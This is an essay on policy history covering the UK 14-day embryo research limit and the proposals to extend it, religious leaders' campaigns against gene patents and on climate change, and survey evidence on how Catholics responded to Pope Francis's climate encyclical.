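The Act became law on 1 November 1990. It created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses and inspects fertility clinics and embryo research. A scientist needs a licence for each project and must show that the project serves a purpose listed in the Act, such as treating infertility or understanding miscarriage. The HFEA cannot license anyone to grow an embryo past 14 days, and anyone who does so faces up to ten years in prison.

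### Why the limit lasted

For most of its history, the limit barely restricted scientists. Greely (2022) reports in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* that for most of the past 40 years nobody could keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days, half the time the law allowed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, suggests that the rule may never have been a moral constraint, only a "pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept".

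The timing supports Smajdor's explanation. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York reported growing embryos for nearly two weeks and then stopping because of the limit. Scientists and other scholars began to question the limit that same year. But the small burden on scientists explains why they left the rule alone, not why opponents of research never managed to replace it with a ban.

Free votes help explain why the rule survived. No party had adopted the rule as its own policy, so a new government gained nothing by repealing its predecessor's law. Members who lost could not blame a party leader for forcing the result. The 1985 vote for Powell's ban was also free, however. Free votes made the result easier to accept, but the rule survived because a majority still supported research in 2000 and 2008, as it had in 1990.

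The HFEA reassured people who would accept research only if someone oversaw it. It also kept arguments over single experiments out of Parliament. Ruth Deech, a former chair, recalled in a Lords debate that its members had included "a bishop, a rabbi and an actress" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). More recently, a retired Anglican bishop, Graham James, chaired the committee that decides on licences. Religious people who could accept some research therefore helped run the system, though those who rejected all of it could hardly take part. Still, the limit itself does not require a regulator. Matthews and Gallego Marquez found that several other countries had put it into law without creating a specialised agency.

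Setting the limit as a number of days helped because everyone could understand it and nobody could change it unnoticed. A scientist who wanted a fifteenth day would have to ask Parliament. But a 17-day limit would have been just as clear, so clarity cannot explain why the limit faced no serious challenge until scientists could reach it. The most convincing explanation is that the limit barely restricted scientists' work and a stable majority in Parliament supported it. The regulator probably mattered most in 2000 and 2008, when legislators needed to trust someone to supervise new uses.

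### The American funding ban

The United States shows how the 14-day limit fared without the rest of the British system. In 1994 a panel advising the National Institutes of Health recommended federal funding for some embryo research, generally within 14 days. President Clinton refused to fund the creation of embryos for research. Congress then went further with the Dickey–Wicker Amendment, which became law in January 1996. It forbids the health department to fund research that creates or destroys human embryos, and Congress has kept renewing it in the department's annual budget.

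The amendment restricts only federal money. A company or private university can create and destroy embryos with its own funds unless state law forbids it, and state laws vary widely. Opponents of embryo research have ensured that their federal taxes do not pay for it, while privately funded scientists have kept their freedom. But there is no national rule about what a laboratory may do, and no national body licenses the research as the HFEA does.

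American scientists have nevertheless generally observed the 14-day limit as a professional guideline. The New York team that stopped in 2016 worked at Rockefeller University, a private institution, and no federal law required it to stop. Scientists can thus follow a clear numerical limit backed by their profession without free votes or a regulator, at least while the limit does little to hinder their research. But in many states, nobody could prosecute a laboratory that ignored the guideline. Deech told the Lords that people regard the United States as the "Wild West" of fertility medicine.

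### The proposals to extend the limit

In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, stopped prohibiting research beyond 14 days but did not propose a new limit. It asked national science academies and others to discuss the question with the public. If a country's public supported longer research and its laws allowed it, specialist reviewers could consider individual projects.

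In Britain, the regulator itself asked for a change. HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 November 2024* (2024) record that a "clear majority" of its members wanted to extend the limit, and that they chose a new fixed maximum of 28 days. Researchers would have to justify each project that went past day 14 and ask for no more time than it needed. Members hoped to learn why many pregnancies fail between the second and fourth weeks and how some congenital conditions begin. The Health Council of the Netherlands had also recommended 28 days in 2023.

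Only Parliament can change the limit, and it has not yet considered a bill to do so. In the June 2026 debate, Deech asked the government for a select committee and a draft bill. She also suggested letting ministers extend the limit by statutory instrument, a form of legislation that Parliament can approve without passing a new Act. The minister replied that the government had no time to reform the Act in the current session, though it was considering its options.

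On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that advises on ethics in medicine and biology, concluded an 18-month review. It recommended a maximum of 30 days, so that scientists could study how the neural tube closes and how organs begin to form. Each project past day 14 would have its own time limit, which the HFEA would enforce as a condition of the licence. A few months earlier, the Council had said the review aimed to map the options, not advocate one.

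The council had also commissioned a public dialogue with more than 200 people. Local organisations held discussions with 129 of them, often from groups that researchers seldom consult. About 100 others, chosen to broadly reflect the population, met six times as a citizens' summit and heard from specialists in science, ethics, law and faith. Sciencewise reports that most participants at the summit wanted a fixed legal limit but disagreed about where to put it. They thought research should stop before an embryo could feel pain. The organisers did not ask them to vote on the options, so the dialogue is only weak evidence of support for 30 days, though it is good evidence of support for some limit.

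Scientists were less divided than the public. Robin Lovell-Badge, of the Francis Crick Institute in London, welcomed the proposal because so little is known about how organs form between days 14 and 30. Smajdor objected that participants had heard about the likely benefits from the scientists who stood to gain. She also thinks the stem cell cures that scientists promised in the early years of embryo research now look exaggerated.

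A different technology may make any limit on days less important. Scientists can now grow structures that resemble early embryos from stem cells, without egg or sperm. British law does not clearly cover these embryo models, and a limit that counts days from fertilisation has no starting point for them. Australia treats some of the models as embryos, which the Nuffield Council says has effectively halted research on them there. The council wants British law to treat them separately from embryos and ban implanting them. In the meantime, a voluntary code from 2024 covers them, much as a voluntary body applied the 14-day limit before 1990.

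### Whether moving the limit breaks a bargain

Opponents of embryo research say the public accepted it on the understanding that it would stop at 14 days. Michael Robinson, director of the Society for the Protection of Unborn Children, told LifeNews that the original limit was presented as firm, and that the cures promised when Parliament legalised the research had not appeared (*British Scientists Want to Create More Human-Animal Embryos for Experimentation*, 2026). Some critics of the Warnock report predicted in the 1980s that the limit would move. It now looks as though scientists accepted the limit while it didn't hinder their work and asked for a new one as soon as it did.

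Supporters of an extension can reply that nobody promised to keep the number forever. Parliament revised the Act in 2001 and 2008, and could have changed the limit either time. Warnock admitted in 2017 that it "might have been a different number, though not very greatly different". Robinson's society also has a weak claim to have been wronged, because it opposed the research from the start and gave up nothing in exchange for the limit.

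But Warnock's remark does little to support the case for 30 days. That is more than twice the current limit, and by then the embryo has a beating heart and a closed neural tube. Warnock also said in 2017 that the limit should stay at 14 days for the time being. The HFEA acknowledges that some people who accept the current rule take a similar view, and want scientists to learn more from the first 14 days before asking for longer.

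Those who accepted embryo research because it stopped at 14 days have the best claim to have made a bargain. The Bishop of Chelmsford had several cycles of IVF before the birth of her three children. In the June debate, reported in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Chelmsford speaks in debate on fertility treatments* (2026), she acknowledged that research beyond 14 days might lead to treatments but opposed it because "individuation and identity are significant to moral status". Better methods of growing embryos do not change when twinning ends, so they give her no reason to move the limit.

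Someone who accepted 14 days to rule out pain, by contrast, could accept the extension without abandoning a principle. An embryo at 30 days has the beginnings of a nervous system, but almost all scientists think it is still months from being able to feel anything. For 40 years it made no practical difference which of McLaren's reasons people held, because all of the reasons supported the same limit. Now the reasons support different limits, and an incompletely theorized agreement offers no way to choose between them.

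A new limit would also need a justification that still holds once scientists can keep embryos alive for 30 days, or they might ask for another extension. The HFEA's members noted that after day 28 researchers can study tissue from miscarriages and abortions instead of growing embryos. Greely proposes a limit of four or five weeks on similar grounds. If they are right, the limit would again do little to hinder research, because scientists would have little need to grow embryos for longer. But an opponent of abortion could hardly endorse a limit that depends on a supply of aborted tissue, and the limit would change if that supply ran out. The Nuffield Council's interest in the neural tube explains why scientists want to reach day 30 but gives them less reason to stop there. Parliament could make a second extension harder by stating in the Act what evidence would justify one, which it did not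 do in 1990.

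## Recruiting religious leaders: gene patents in 1995 and climate change in 2006–2008

A single archbishop made it easier for Christian legislators in Britain to support embryo research. Secular campaigners in the United States have sought similar help from religious leaders, sometimes in large numbers. In 1995 a critic of biotechnology gathered about 185 of them to oppose patents on genes and animals. In 2006 a Harvard psychiatrist and an evangelical lobbyist brought scientists and evangelicals together over climate change and species loss. Both efforts attracted national press coverage, but neither led Congress to pass a law.

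A leader's support helps a campaign most when the leader has recognised authority to commit an organisation or its members to a position. Most of the people who signed in 1995 and 2007 could speak only for themselves.

### The Joint Appeal Against Human and Animal Patenting

A patent lets its holder stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, which was 17 years in the United States for most of the twentieth century. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a genetically modified microbe could be patented. Harvard University patented a mouse with an added cancer gene in 1988, and by September 1993 the National Institutes of Health had applied for patents on 6,122 fragments of human genes. Applicants argued that a gene isolated from the body is a human product, even if its sequence is natural.

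Jeremy Rifkin, who later organised the left-wing statement against cloning, ran the Foundation on Economic Trends in Washington. The Roanoke Times (1995) credited the campaign against these patents to Rifkin and a task force on genetics within the United Methodist Church. They recruited religious leaders by letter. In the part of the letter that survives in BioCentury's *The appeal for petitioners*, they welcomed the prospect of curing disease, warned that companies could now patent human embryos and genes, and enclosed a partial list of people who had already signed.

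William Friend, one of the 91 Catholic bishops who signed the statement, gives its three-sentence text in *An Introduction to Genes and Patents*. The signatories declared that they "oppose the patenting of human and animal life-forms". They were disturbed that the Patent Office had allowed patents on "human body parts" and engineered animals. They reasoned that God created humans and animals, so nobody should patent them as human inventions.

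The organisers presented the statement in Washington on 18 May 1995. Its supporters came from about 80 faiths and denominations and included Protestants, Catholics, Jews, Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists. An atheist could hardly have signed a statement based on God's ownership of life, and secular groups with similar aims worked separately. In June, consumer, environmental and indigenous organisations met in the Adirondack Mountains and adopted their own declaration against gene patents, according to BioCentury's *More gene patenting foes emerge* (1995).

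### Different readings of the same three sentences

Participants objected to anyone owning genes and feared that patent monopolies would make medicines expensive. The organisers stressed that participants did not oppose using genetic engineering to make drugs or cure diseases. But the statement didn't mention any of this, so scientists could easily portray the signatories as a threat to medical research.

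The statement also left out what the government should do. The Roanoke Times' *Religious Leaders Speak Against Patenting Genes* (1995) reported that the signatories wanted a moratorium on gene patents until Congress could ban them. Richard Land, who led the public policy agency of the Southern Baptist Convention, the country's largest Protestant denomination, treated human genes and animals differently. In First Things' *Patenting Life*, he and Ben Mitchell argued that human genetic material should never be patentable because human beings bear the image of God. They asked only for a moratorium on animal patents, since they accepted that people may own animals. They objected to one company controlling a whole class of animal, and quoted Leon Kass's remark that owning a mule is different from owning "mule".

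Friend wanted less than either. Eight days before the press conference, he wrote that Catholics had to treat human and animal genes as separate moral questions, though the statement combined them. He acknowledged that some people might consider the appeal a "less than perfect way" to start a public discussion, but defended it because it got religious leaders involved. He also listed questions that religious leaders probably had about patents, including whether the law already excluded the human body. If he was right, some leaders had condemned patents on body parts without knowing whether the law allowed them.

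This vagueness probably helped the organisers. BioCentury's *The potential for a bigger agenda* (1995) noted that Rifkin and some of his partners had long opposed biotechnology, but had now won over many leaders who had never spoken about it. The trade publication suggested that their ambiguous statements were part of the reason. A bishop who wanted a discussion and a Baptist who wanted a ban could both sign, but a legislator who agreed with them would not have known what bill to write.

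The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters opposed the statement in First Things, accusing the signatories of lending religious authority to Rifkin's hostility to technology. He argued that Christians and Jews believe that God is sacred, not nature, and that God expects people to use their creativity to relieve suffering. He had heard one of the coalition's leaders, Rabbi David Saperstein, describe a duty to reduce suffering, and asked why the statement ignored it. Land had made the statement harder to defend by telling reporters that altering life forms was "a revolt against the sovereignty of God", which sounded like an objection to the research itself.

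Peters also complained that the signatories misunderstood the law, because the Patent Office did not patent things as they exist in nature. But the office treated an isolated gene as an invention, which many opponents of gene patents considered a legal fiction. Peters himself wanted policy to preserve "the distinction between discovery and invention", according to *Patented Genes* in Issues in Science and Technology. An international body of genome scientists and the left-leaning Council for Responsible Genetics had both opposed patents on naturally occurring DNA sequences. A statement limited to those sequences might have kept most of the religious signatories and won over some of their scientific critics.

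### What the Southern Baptists voted for

A bishop's signature did not commit the Catholic Church to a policy on gene patents. Pope John Paul II had said in 1994 that he was glad many researchers had refused to patent discoveries about the human genome, but Friend acknowledged that the Church had not completed a full moral analysis of the subject.

The Southern Baptists followed a formal procedure at their annual meeting in Atlanta, a month after the press conference. BioCentury's *Latest move by gene patent foes* (1995) reported that a committee would first decide whether to put a resolution before the 25,000 people attending. The committee put one forward, and the attendees passed it on a voice vote. Land estimated that 95 per cent were in favour, according to BioCentury's *Baptists start a call for patent moratorium* (1995).

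The Southern Baptist Convention's (1995) resolution cited the May press conference but was more precise than the Joint Appeal. It encouraged research into genetic diseases and called on the President, Congress, the National Institutes of Health and the Patent Office to act. It asked for an immediate moratorium, rather than a permanent ban, on patenting human and animal genes "until a full and complete discussion has occurred". Southern Baptist resolutions do not bind local churches, and few of the denomination's 15.6 million members had taken part in the vote. Still, Land could now tell a senator what the meeting had decided, while most of Rifkin's signatories could report only their own opinions.

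### Why patenting continued

The Biotechnology Industry Organization, which represented 560 companies, replied at once that investors would not pay for drug research without patents. Its president, Carl Feldbaum, pointed to 29 biotech drugs already on sale, and the group planned to rally patients who had benefited from them. It soon decided that a public fight was unnecessary. By July, BioCentury's *No aiding and abetting* (1995) described the religious campaign as a "small flare-up" that politicians had barely noticed, and the industry's strategy was to avoid escalating it.

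That strategy made sense because existing law favoured the industry. Companies could keep getting patents unless Congress passed a new law or the Patent Office changed its practice. The coalition delivered its statement to every member of Congress, but nobody had introduced a bill. Southern Baptists talked of pressing prominent politicians in their denomination, including President Clinton, but no moratorium followed. By 2008 there were between 3,000 and 5,000 American patents on human genes, according to The Hastings Center's *Gene Patents* (2008).

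Opponents eventually won part of what they wanted in court. In 2009 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) challenged a company's patents on two genes linked to breast cancer. The plaintiffs included scientists, patients and the Boston Women's Health Book Collective, the feminist group that had opposed human cloning. The Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, as Land's agency was by then called, supported the ACLU in a statement that repeated whole sentences from Land and Mitchell's article about the image of God. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that nobody can patent a naturally occurring stretch of DNA merely by isolating it, though laboratory-made copies can still qualify.

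The judges relied on the rule that products of nature are not inventions, which did not require a view about God. The Joint Appeal deserves little credit for a lawsuit that others brought 14 years later. But the Southern Baptists had kept their position throughout, and they could support the ACLU on this one question without writing a joint statement or agreeing about anything else.

### The retreat in Georgia

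Evangelicals are Protestants who emphasise the authority of the Bible and personal conversion. The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) is an American umbrella group that had more than 50 member denominations in 2008. At a conference in Oxford in 2002, its chief lobbyist, Richard Cizik, talked to Sir John Houghton, a climate scientist who was also an evangelical, and became convinced that climate change was a serious threat.

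Bazilchuk (2007), in *Initiatives*, traces the alliance with scientists to a lunch between Cizik and Eric Chivian, who directed a centre on health and the environment at Harvard Medical School. They agreed that they could work to protect life without settling how it began. Late in 2006 they invited 28 scientists and evangelical leaders, most of whom had never met, to a private retreat on a plantation in Georgia.

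James McCarthy, a Harvard oceanographer, recalled in Inside Higher Ed that he had expected to get stuck in an argument about the age of the Earth. Instead, the participants discussed their prejudices openly. The scientists had imagined "Bible-thumping, fire-breathing" evangelicals, while the evangelicals had pictured "latte-sipping, New York Times-reading" elites, according to Religion News Service (2007). Capital News Service reported that the scientists had also assumed the evangelicals drove Hummers. Several participants said at a press conference that they had come to like each other. They were there to promote their alliance and had good reason to be positive, but McCarthy gave much the same account four years later.

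Many in the group began to say "creation" when they meant the natural world. To an evangelical, the word implied a creator and a duty to care for what belongs to God, but a biologist could use it without giving up evolution. E. O. Wilson, a secular humanist who attended, had just published *The Creation*, a book written as a letter to a Southern Baptist pastor. Many evangelicals distrusted "environmentalism", which they associated with left-wing politics and nature worship, and "creation" let them discuss the subject without adopting that label.

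On 17 January 2007 the group published "An Urgent Call to Action" with 28 signatures, and Baptist News Global printed the text. The signatories wrote that human behaviour was endangering life on Earth through climate change, pollution and habitat destruction. They handled their different worldviews more carefully than the Joint Appeal had, calling the protection of nature a religious obligation "for many of us", which left room for signatories who had other reasons. All of them could share a concern for the very poor, who suffer first when their environment fails.

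This was close to an overlapping consensus, since believers and non-believers endorsed the same duty for their own moral reasons. It was also abstract, because the signatories asked for "fundamental change in values, lifestyles and public policies" but did not name a policy. Senators from both parties, including Barack Obama, sent messages of support, which committed them to very little.

### Whom Cizik spoke for

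The dispute about Cizik's mandate was a year old by then. In February 2006 a separate group of 86 evangelical leaders had launched the Evangelical Climate Initiative, which called for a federal law to cut carbon dioxide emissions. A few weeks earlier, 22 other leaders, including James Dobson of Focus on the Family, had sent the NAE a letter urging it not to take a position on climate change. The Alabama Baptist's *Evangelicals cold about global-warming position* quotes their argument that global warming was "not a consensus issue". The letter came from the Interfaith Stewardship Alliance, whose spokesman, the theologian Calvin Beisner, thought warming was mostly natural and that limits on fossil fuels would delay poor people's access to electricity.

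Cizik had signed the initiative's statement but withdrew his name. According to Christianity Today, 34 of the other signatories sat on the NAE's board or executive committee. Many of the people who governed the association therefore agreed with Cizik, but the association had no policy on global warming, only a general commitment to "creation care" that its board had adopted in 2004.

The Urgent Call reopened the question. David Gushee, who helped draft it, wrote that its evangelical signatories did not claim to represent an evangelical consensus. But the text named the NAE as one of the meeting's two conveners, and a notice to journalists had described the NAE as leading the effort. Beisner told Christian Headlines that a board member had informed him the board had taken no official action. He also worried that evangelicals who worked with scientists committed to a purely natural view of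 the world would find it harder to preach the gospel plainly.

The confusion reached the Senate within weeks. At a hearing that February, Senator Joe Lieberman cited Cizik as proof that prominent evangelicals believed human behaviour was endangering the Earth. Senator James Inhofe, who called man-made warming a hoax, answered that the NAE had rejected Cizik's ideas. Christianity Today's *Climate Change Is Here to Stay* (2007) reports that Leith Anderson, the NAE's interim president, was astonished, because the association had not discussed rejecting anything. Inhofe would have found his claim harder to make if the board had published one sentence stating what it had and had not decided.

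In March, Dobson and 24 others asked the NAE's chairman to rein in Cizik or encourage him to resign. They accused him of drawing attention away from "the great moral issues of our time", such as abortion. None of them belonged to the NAE, and reporters had the letter before the chairman did, which annoyed even some of Cizik's critics. Religion News Service (2007) later reported that the board took no action against him and reaffirmed its general statement on creation care. Land had refused to sign the letter, but he thought Cizik was "well in advance of his constituency".

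### Cizik's resignation

Cizik resigned on 10 December 2008. In a radio interview eight days earlier, mostly about the environment, he had said he was "shifting" on same-sex relationships and believed in civil unions. He also said that he had voted for Obama in the primary and that the government might supply contraception to reduce unintended pregnancies. In Christianity Today's *Richard Cizik Resigns from the National Association of Evangelicals* (2008), Anderson attributed the departure to "a loss of trust in his credibility as a spokesperson". In a separate interview with the magazine, Anderson said the problem was "not the part about the environment".

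There are good reasons to believe Anderson. He had signed the Evangelical Climate Initiative as a pastor, and in 2007 he defended Cizik against demands for his dismissal. He said those demands came from outsiders, whereas in 2008 the NAE's own members complained. He also thought most members cared more about marriage than about any position on the climate.

The dispute over climate change may still have contributed. Tony Perkins of the Family Research Council, who had signed the 2007 letter, responded to the radio interview by telling his readers to beware of environmentalism. Two years of public argument had probably reduced the goodwill that might have saved Cizik. But the board had let him go beyond the NAE's official positions on climate change, where it had no policy for him to contradict. It would not let him appear to depart from the NAE's formal opposition to same-sex marriage and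 to the legal recognition of other households as equivalent to families.

The reason for Cizik's resignation hardly mattered to the alliance, which had relied on him. Chivian said in Christianity Today's *What Cizik's Resignation Means for Creation Care* (2008) that the new relationship between scientists and evangelicals "wouldn't have happened without Richard's efforts". More than 50 evangelicals wrote to the NAE asking it to continue his work, but the alliance had still lost an officer who had spent 28 years there. An organiser who depends on one religious partner can lose that partner because of the partner's views on unrelated subjects.

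### The climate bill

In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed the first climate bill to get through either chamber. It would have set a declining limit on greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. Eight Republicans voted for it. That October, Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, joined the Democrat John Kerry in calling for a bipartisan bill in the Senate. Graham reversed his position in the summer of 2010, and the legislation died without a vote in July.

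*Spreading the Gospel of Climate Change* (Bean and Teles 2015) is the fullest account of the evangelical side of this campaign. It focuses on the Evangelical Climate Initiative, which had more money and a more definite political aim than Chivian and Cizik's alliance. The Hewlett Foundation funded both the initiative and the project that produced the study, but the study is quite critical of environmental funders.

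Bean and Teles blame the bill's failure mainly on party politics. Environmentalists needed Republican votes because Democrats from coal states were bound to defect. Between 2007 and 2010, conservative think tanks, broadcasters and the Tea Party movement pressed Republicans to refuse all cooperation with Obama. A Republican who supported a climate bill risked losing the next primary. Bean and Teles infer that this pressure changed Graham's mind, though they have no direct evidence of his dealings with his party.

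The same politics limited what evangelicals could do. White evangelicals are among the Republican Party's most important supporters, and their leaders had business allies who expected to pay heavily for limits on carbon emissions. Barrett Duke, Land's policy director, told the researchers that he was willing to listen at first. He attended a presentation by Houghton in 2004 and took home a stack of books. The cost of the proposed remedies troubled him more than the science did, and by 2006 he had also decided that humans were not causing the warming.

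Duke said that a magazine picture of Cizik appearing to walk on water "really brought it to a head". The picture appeared in May 2006, six months before the retreat in Georgia, so the alliance did not start the backlash, but the alliance did make Cizik more prominent and therefore a more useful target. The opposition kept growing after he left. Veldman (2019), in *The Gospel of Climate Skepticism*, finds that leaders of the Christian Right promoted climate scepticism as the biblical position between 2006 and 2015.

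The alliance created friendships, a shared statement and much publicity, but there is no evidence that it changed a vote in Congress. Even if Cizik had kept his job, Republican senators would have faced the same threat from primary voters, and the bill would probably have failed.

### Signatures without supporters

Bean and Teles distinguish convening power, the ability to bring leaders together and get them to sign something, from mobilised power, which comes from having organised supporters who want a policy badly enough to fight for it. In their view, the climate initiative had only convening power. None of its well-known pastors publicly criticised Dobson for attacking Cizik. One signatory, the magazine editor Andy Crouch, described himself as "just part of the shimmering penumbra of signatures".

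The Joint Appeal had the same weakness, though nobody attacked its signatories hard enough to expose it. In both campaigns, the organisers collected names by asking leaders to sign a short, general text. Signing required very little of them, so it gave almost no indication of what they would do next.

The main advantage of the 2006 retreat over Rifkin's letters was personal contact. People who had spent days together were more likely to understand what they were signing and to answer each other's calls. The group later travelled to Alaska to see the effects of warming. But a retreat changes only those who attend, and Inside Higher Ed reported that some of the travellers went back to doubting climate science. Evangelicals have no pope to pass a decision down, and Peter Illyn, an evangelical environmentalist, estimated that they had "probably 100,000 gatekeepers", most of them local pastors.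 Illyn told Bean and Teles that opponents did not have to win the argument, because a busy pastor who saw any controversy would choose another cause.

Local work in Georgia went better. The Episcopal priest Alexis Chase helped congregations save energy, and many of the people she met were Southern Baptists who did not want to discuss climate policy in church. At the end of a class on cutting household bills, her organisation gave people a phone number to call about three proposed coal plants. Members of five Southern Baptist churches called their electricity cooperative, and the developers dropped two of the plants, partly because of those calls. Chase had spent months earning trust, and she asked for a specific action that did not require anyone to take a side in national politics. Experiments can show better than these cases whether leaders' statements change churchgoers' opinions.

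Funding caused trouble too. The Hewlett Foundation, which also funded Planned Parenthood, had given $475,000 for the climate initiative. Baptist Press reported that anti-abortion groups called it immoral for Christian leaders to accept such a grant. The initiative's spokesman replied that the signatories had played no part in the decision to take the money. That was a fair defence of the signatories, but it meant the organisers had exposed them to an attack they could not have prepared for. Funders also shaped the strategy. Jim Ball, who directed the evangelical network behind the initiative, said foundations preferred to pay for advertisements about a bill. He thought organising churches around a policy would take three to five years, which was longer than most grants lasted.

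The Southern Baptists show how much a formal decision can matter. Land had a vote behind him when he campaigned against gene patents. In March 2008 Jonathan Merritt, a young Southern Baptist writer, launched a declaration on climate change with the support of several prominent figures in the denomination, but without a vote. Merritt recalled that one of Land's researchers phoned him shortly before the launch and warned that Land would e-mail every Southern Baptist to dispute Merritt's right to speak for them. Even with his prominent supporters, Merritt had no answer to that objection.

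### Checks before publishing a joint statement

- Record what each signatory can commit. Print "in a personal capacity" beside the names of those who speak only for themselves, and give the date of the vote beside any organisation that has endorsed the text.
- Show the board of every organisation named in the statement both the text and the press release. The NAE's trouble in January 2007 came partly from a notice to journalists.
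- Ask signatories separately what they want the government to do. If one says "ban it" and another says "discuss it", rewrite the text or present it only as a call for discussion.
- State what the signatories do not oppose. Rifkin's coalition explained at its press conference that it supported medical research, but those words belonged in the statement.
- Have a hostile expert check the facts. A patent lawyer could have told the bishops in an afternoon what the Patent Office did and did not allow.
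- Tell signatories who is paying and what else the funder supports, before they sign.
- Find out which signatories will defend the statement, and one another, when a colleague attacks it on the radio. Five who will are worth more than fifty who won't.
- Have at least two working contacts in each partner organisation, so that the work can continue if one of them resigns.
- Decide what happens the next morning. If there is no bill, sponsor or official to approach, the signatures will have nowhere to go once the reporters leave.

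## Checking whether believers follow their leaders

Richard Cizik had no formal decision behind him when he spoke about climate change as an evangelical leader, but a pope has recognised authority to state what the Catholic Church teaches. His statements are therefore a good test of how much a strong mandate can do. In June 2015 Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, the first encyclical (an authoritative letter from a pope to the Church's clergy and members) devoted to the environment. Francis wrote that there was a solid scientific consensus on global warming, that the poor would suffer most from it, and that Christians had a duty to protect nature. He called for policies to cut carbon emissions drastically within a few years.

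American scholars learned of his plan early enough to survey people before the letter appeared. Catholics then held much the same views as other Americans. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) cites polls in which 71 per cent of Catholics believed in climate change. But 62 per cent of Catholic Democrats thought that humans were causing it, compared with 24 per cent of Catholic Republicans. If Catholics took their views on climate change from the pope, the Republican figure had the most room to rise.

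### Before and after the encyclical

Edward Maibach and colleagues at George Mason University and Yale surveyed the same 905 adults, including 222 Catholics, in about March 2015 and again in October, after Francis visited the United States. The figures below come from accounts of the survey in Quartz (*The Pope Francis effect*), Commonweal, and a 2017 paper by Myers, Roser-Renouf and colleagues (*Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans*).

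| Answer | Group | March | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is happening | All adults | 62% | 66% |
| Global warming is happening | Catholics | 64% | 74% |
| Certain that it is happening | All adults | 34% | 40% |
| Certain that it is happening | Catholics | 31% | 44% |
| It is a major moral issue | Catholics | 18% | 23% |
| Human activity is causing it | Catholics | 57% | 56% |
| Contacted an official about it in the past year | All adults | 9.0% | 8.8% |
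| Avoided products of companies opposed to climate action in the past year | All adults | 19.6% | 21.9% |

Catholics became more certain that the world was warming but no more likely to blame human activity, though Francis had stressed human responsibility. Half said his position had not influenced their views at all. Another 35 per cent said it had, but most of them said only "a little".

The survey had no control group, because everyone in it had lived through the same seven months. Other news from that period could also have changed opinions, such as President Obama's announcement in August of limits on carbon emissions from power plants. Catholics' opinions did change more than those of the public as a whole, which is some evidence of the pope's influence. But the sample included only 222 Catholics, so each Catholic percentage has a margin of error of nearly seven points.

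In *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States*, Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020) used the same survey to make a better comparison, between Catholics who attended church every week and everyone else. They assumed that other news affected both groups equally. The weekly churchgoers became more likely to want Congress, the President, companies and citizens to do more about global warming, and the difference was statistically significant. They also moved towards seeing global warming as a religious issue, and those who had doubted it became more certain that it was happening, but both results narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

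Schonfeld and Winter-Levy also found that support for action rose more with people's certainty about the facts than with their sense that the issue was religious. They conclude that the pope persuaded churchgoers mainly by convincing them that warming was real. But people may instead have come to favour action first and then found the evidence easier to accept.

Other polls from the period also found that the average effect was small. In one that National Catholic Reporter described, 15 per cent of Americans said the encyclical had made them more convinced about global warming and the need to act, and 3 per cent said it had made them less convinced. Catholics gave the same answers as everyone else. YouGov found that the pope's message had changed minds about as much as a report on global temperatures from two government science agencies that January, and the effect of that report had soon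 worn off.

### What people did

The share of adults who had contacted an official hardly changed. But the question covered the previous 12 months, and for people answering in October, about two-thirds of that time fell before the encyclical. A modest rise over the summer could easily have gone unnoticed.

Myers and colleagues therefore asked whether people who had seen more coverage of the pope's message were more likely to act on their concern. This was true of buying from companies that were reducing emissions. Each one-unit increase in concern, slightly more than a standard deviation, multiplied the odds of having done so by about 2.6 among people with high exposure to the message and by 1.6 among those with low exposure. The pattern was similar for willingness to join a campaign, weaker for boycotts, and not statistically significant for contacting officials. People who had shown little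 concern in the spring did not respond to the message.

Legislators notice letters and calls more than purchases, so a campaign for a law would have gained little from these changes. Myers and colleagues think people were willing to do more but did not know how. Francis had urged citizens to pressure governments without explaining whom to call or what to ask for, whereas the congregations in Georgia that helped stop two coal plants had been given a phone number.

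### Conservatives who had heard of the encyclical

Li and colleagues interviewed 2,755 people by telephone, about half in the week before the encyclical and half in the two weeks after it. They included extra Catholics to study them separately. Of those interviewed after the encyclical was published, 29 per cent had heard of it.

Liberals who knew about the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than liberals who did not, while conservatives who knew about it were less concerned than other conservatives. Catholics were divided in the same way. Conservative Catholics who had heard of the encyclical also considered Francis less credible on the moral duty to address climate change, and liberal Catholics who had heard of it considered him more credible.

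Li and colleagues attribute this to cross-pressure, which people feel when two groups they belong to expect different things of them. A conservative Catholic could relieve the pressure by deciding that the pope had spoken outside his area of authority, and prominent politicians had set an example. Jeb Bush, a Catholic seeking the Republican presidential nomination, said he did not get his economic policy from the pope. Rick Santorum, another Catholic Republican, wanted the Church to leave science to scientists.

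These differences were small. The standardised coefficient for the division between liberals and conservatives who knew of the encyclical was 0.11, while for political leaning itself it was 0.32. The comparison also has a serious weakness, because nobody assigned people to hear about the encyclical. People with strong views on climate change probably follow the news more closely, so those who had heard of the encyclical may have been further apart before Francis wrote it.

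To check this, Li and colleagues looked at 602 people they had interviewed both before and after the encyclical's publication. The 175 who learned of it between the two interviews did not become significantly more divided about climate change. Conservatives in this group still tended to give the pope less credit, though Catholic conservatives seemed more reluctant to do so than other conservatives. The evidence that some conservatives discounted the pope is therefore better than the evidence that his message made them more sceptical about climate change.

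Asheley Landrum and colleagues analysed the same 602 people, so their results are not independent confirmation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Boosted His Credibility on Climate Change, Especially Among Liberals* reports that they found knowing about the encyclical had no direct effect on how serious people thought climate change was, but had an indirect effect by making the pope seem more credible, mostly to liberals. Landrum compared this to a politician exciting his base.

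### Experiments with the pope's message

In an experiment, researchers can avoid the problem of who follows the news by choosing at random who sees a message. In *Religious Elite Cues, Internal Division, and the Impact of Pope Francis' Laudato Si'*, Buckley (2020) tested a message from Francis against a similar one from unidentified environmental leaders, using a national sample of Catholic voters in late 2015, so he could separate the effect of the pope from the effect of the argument.

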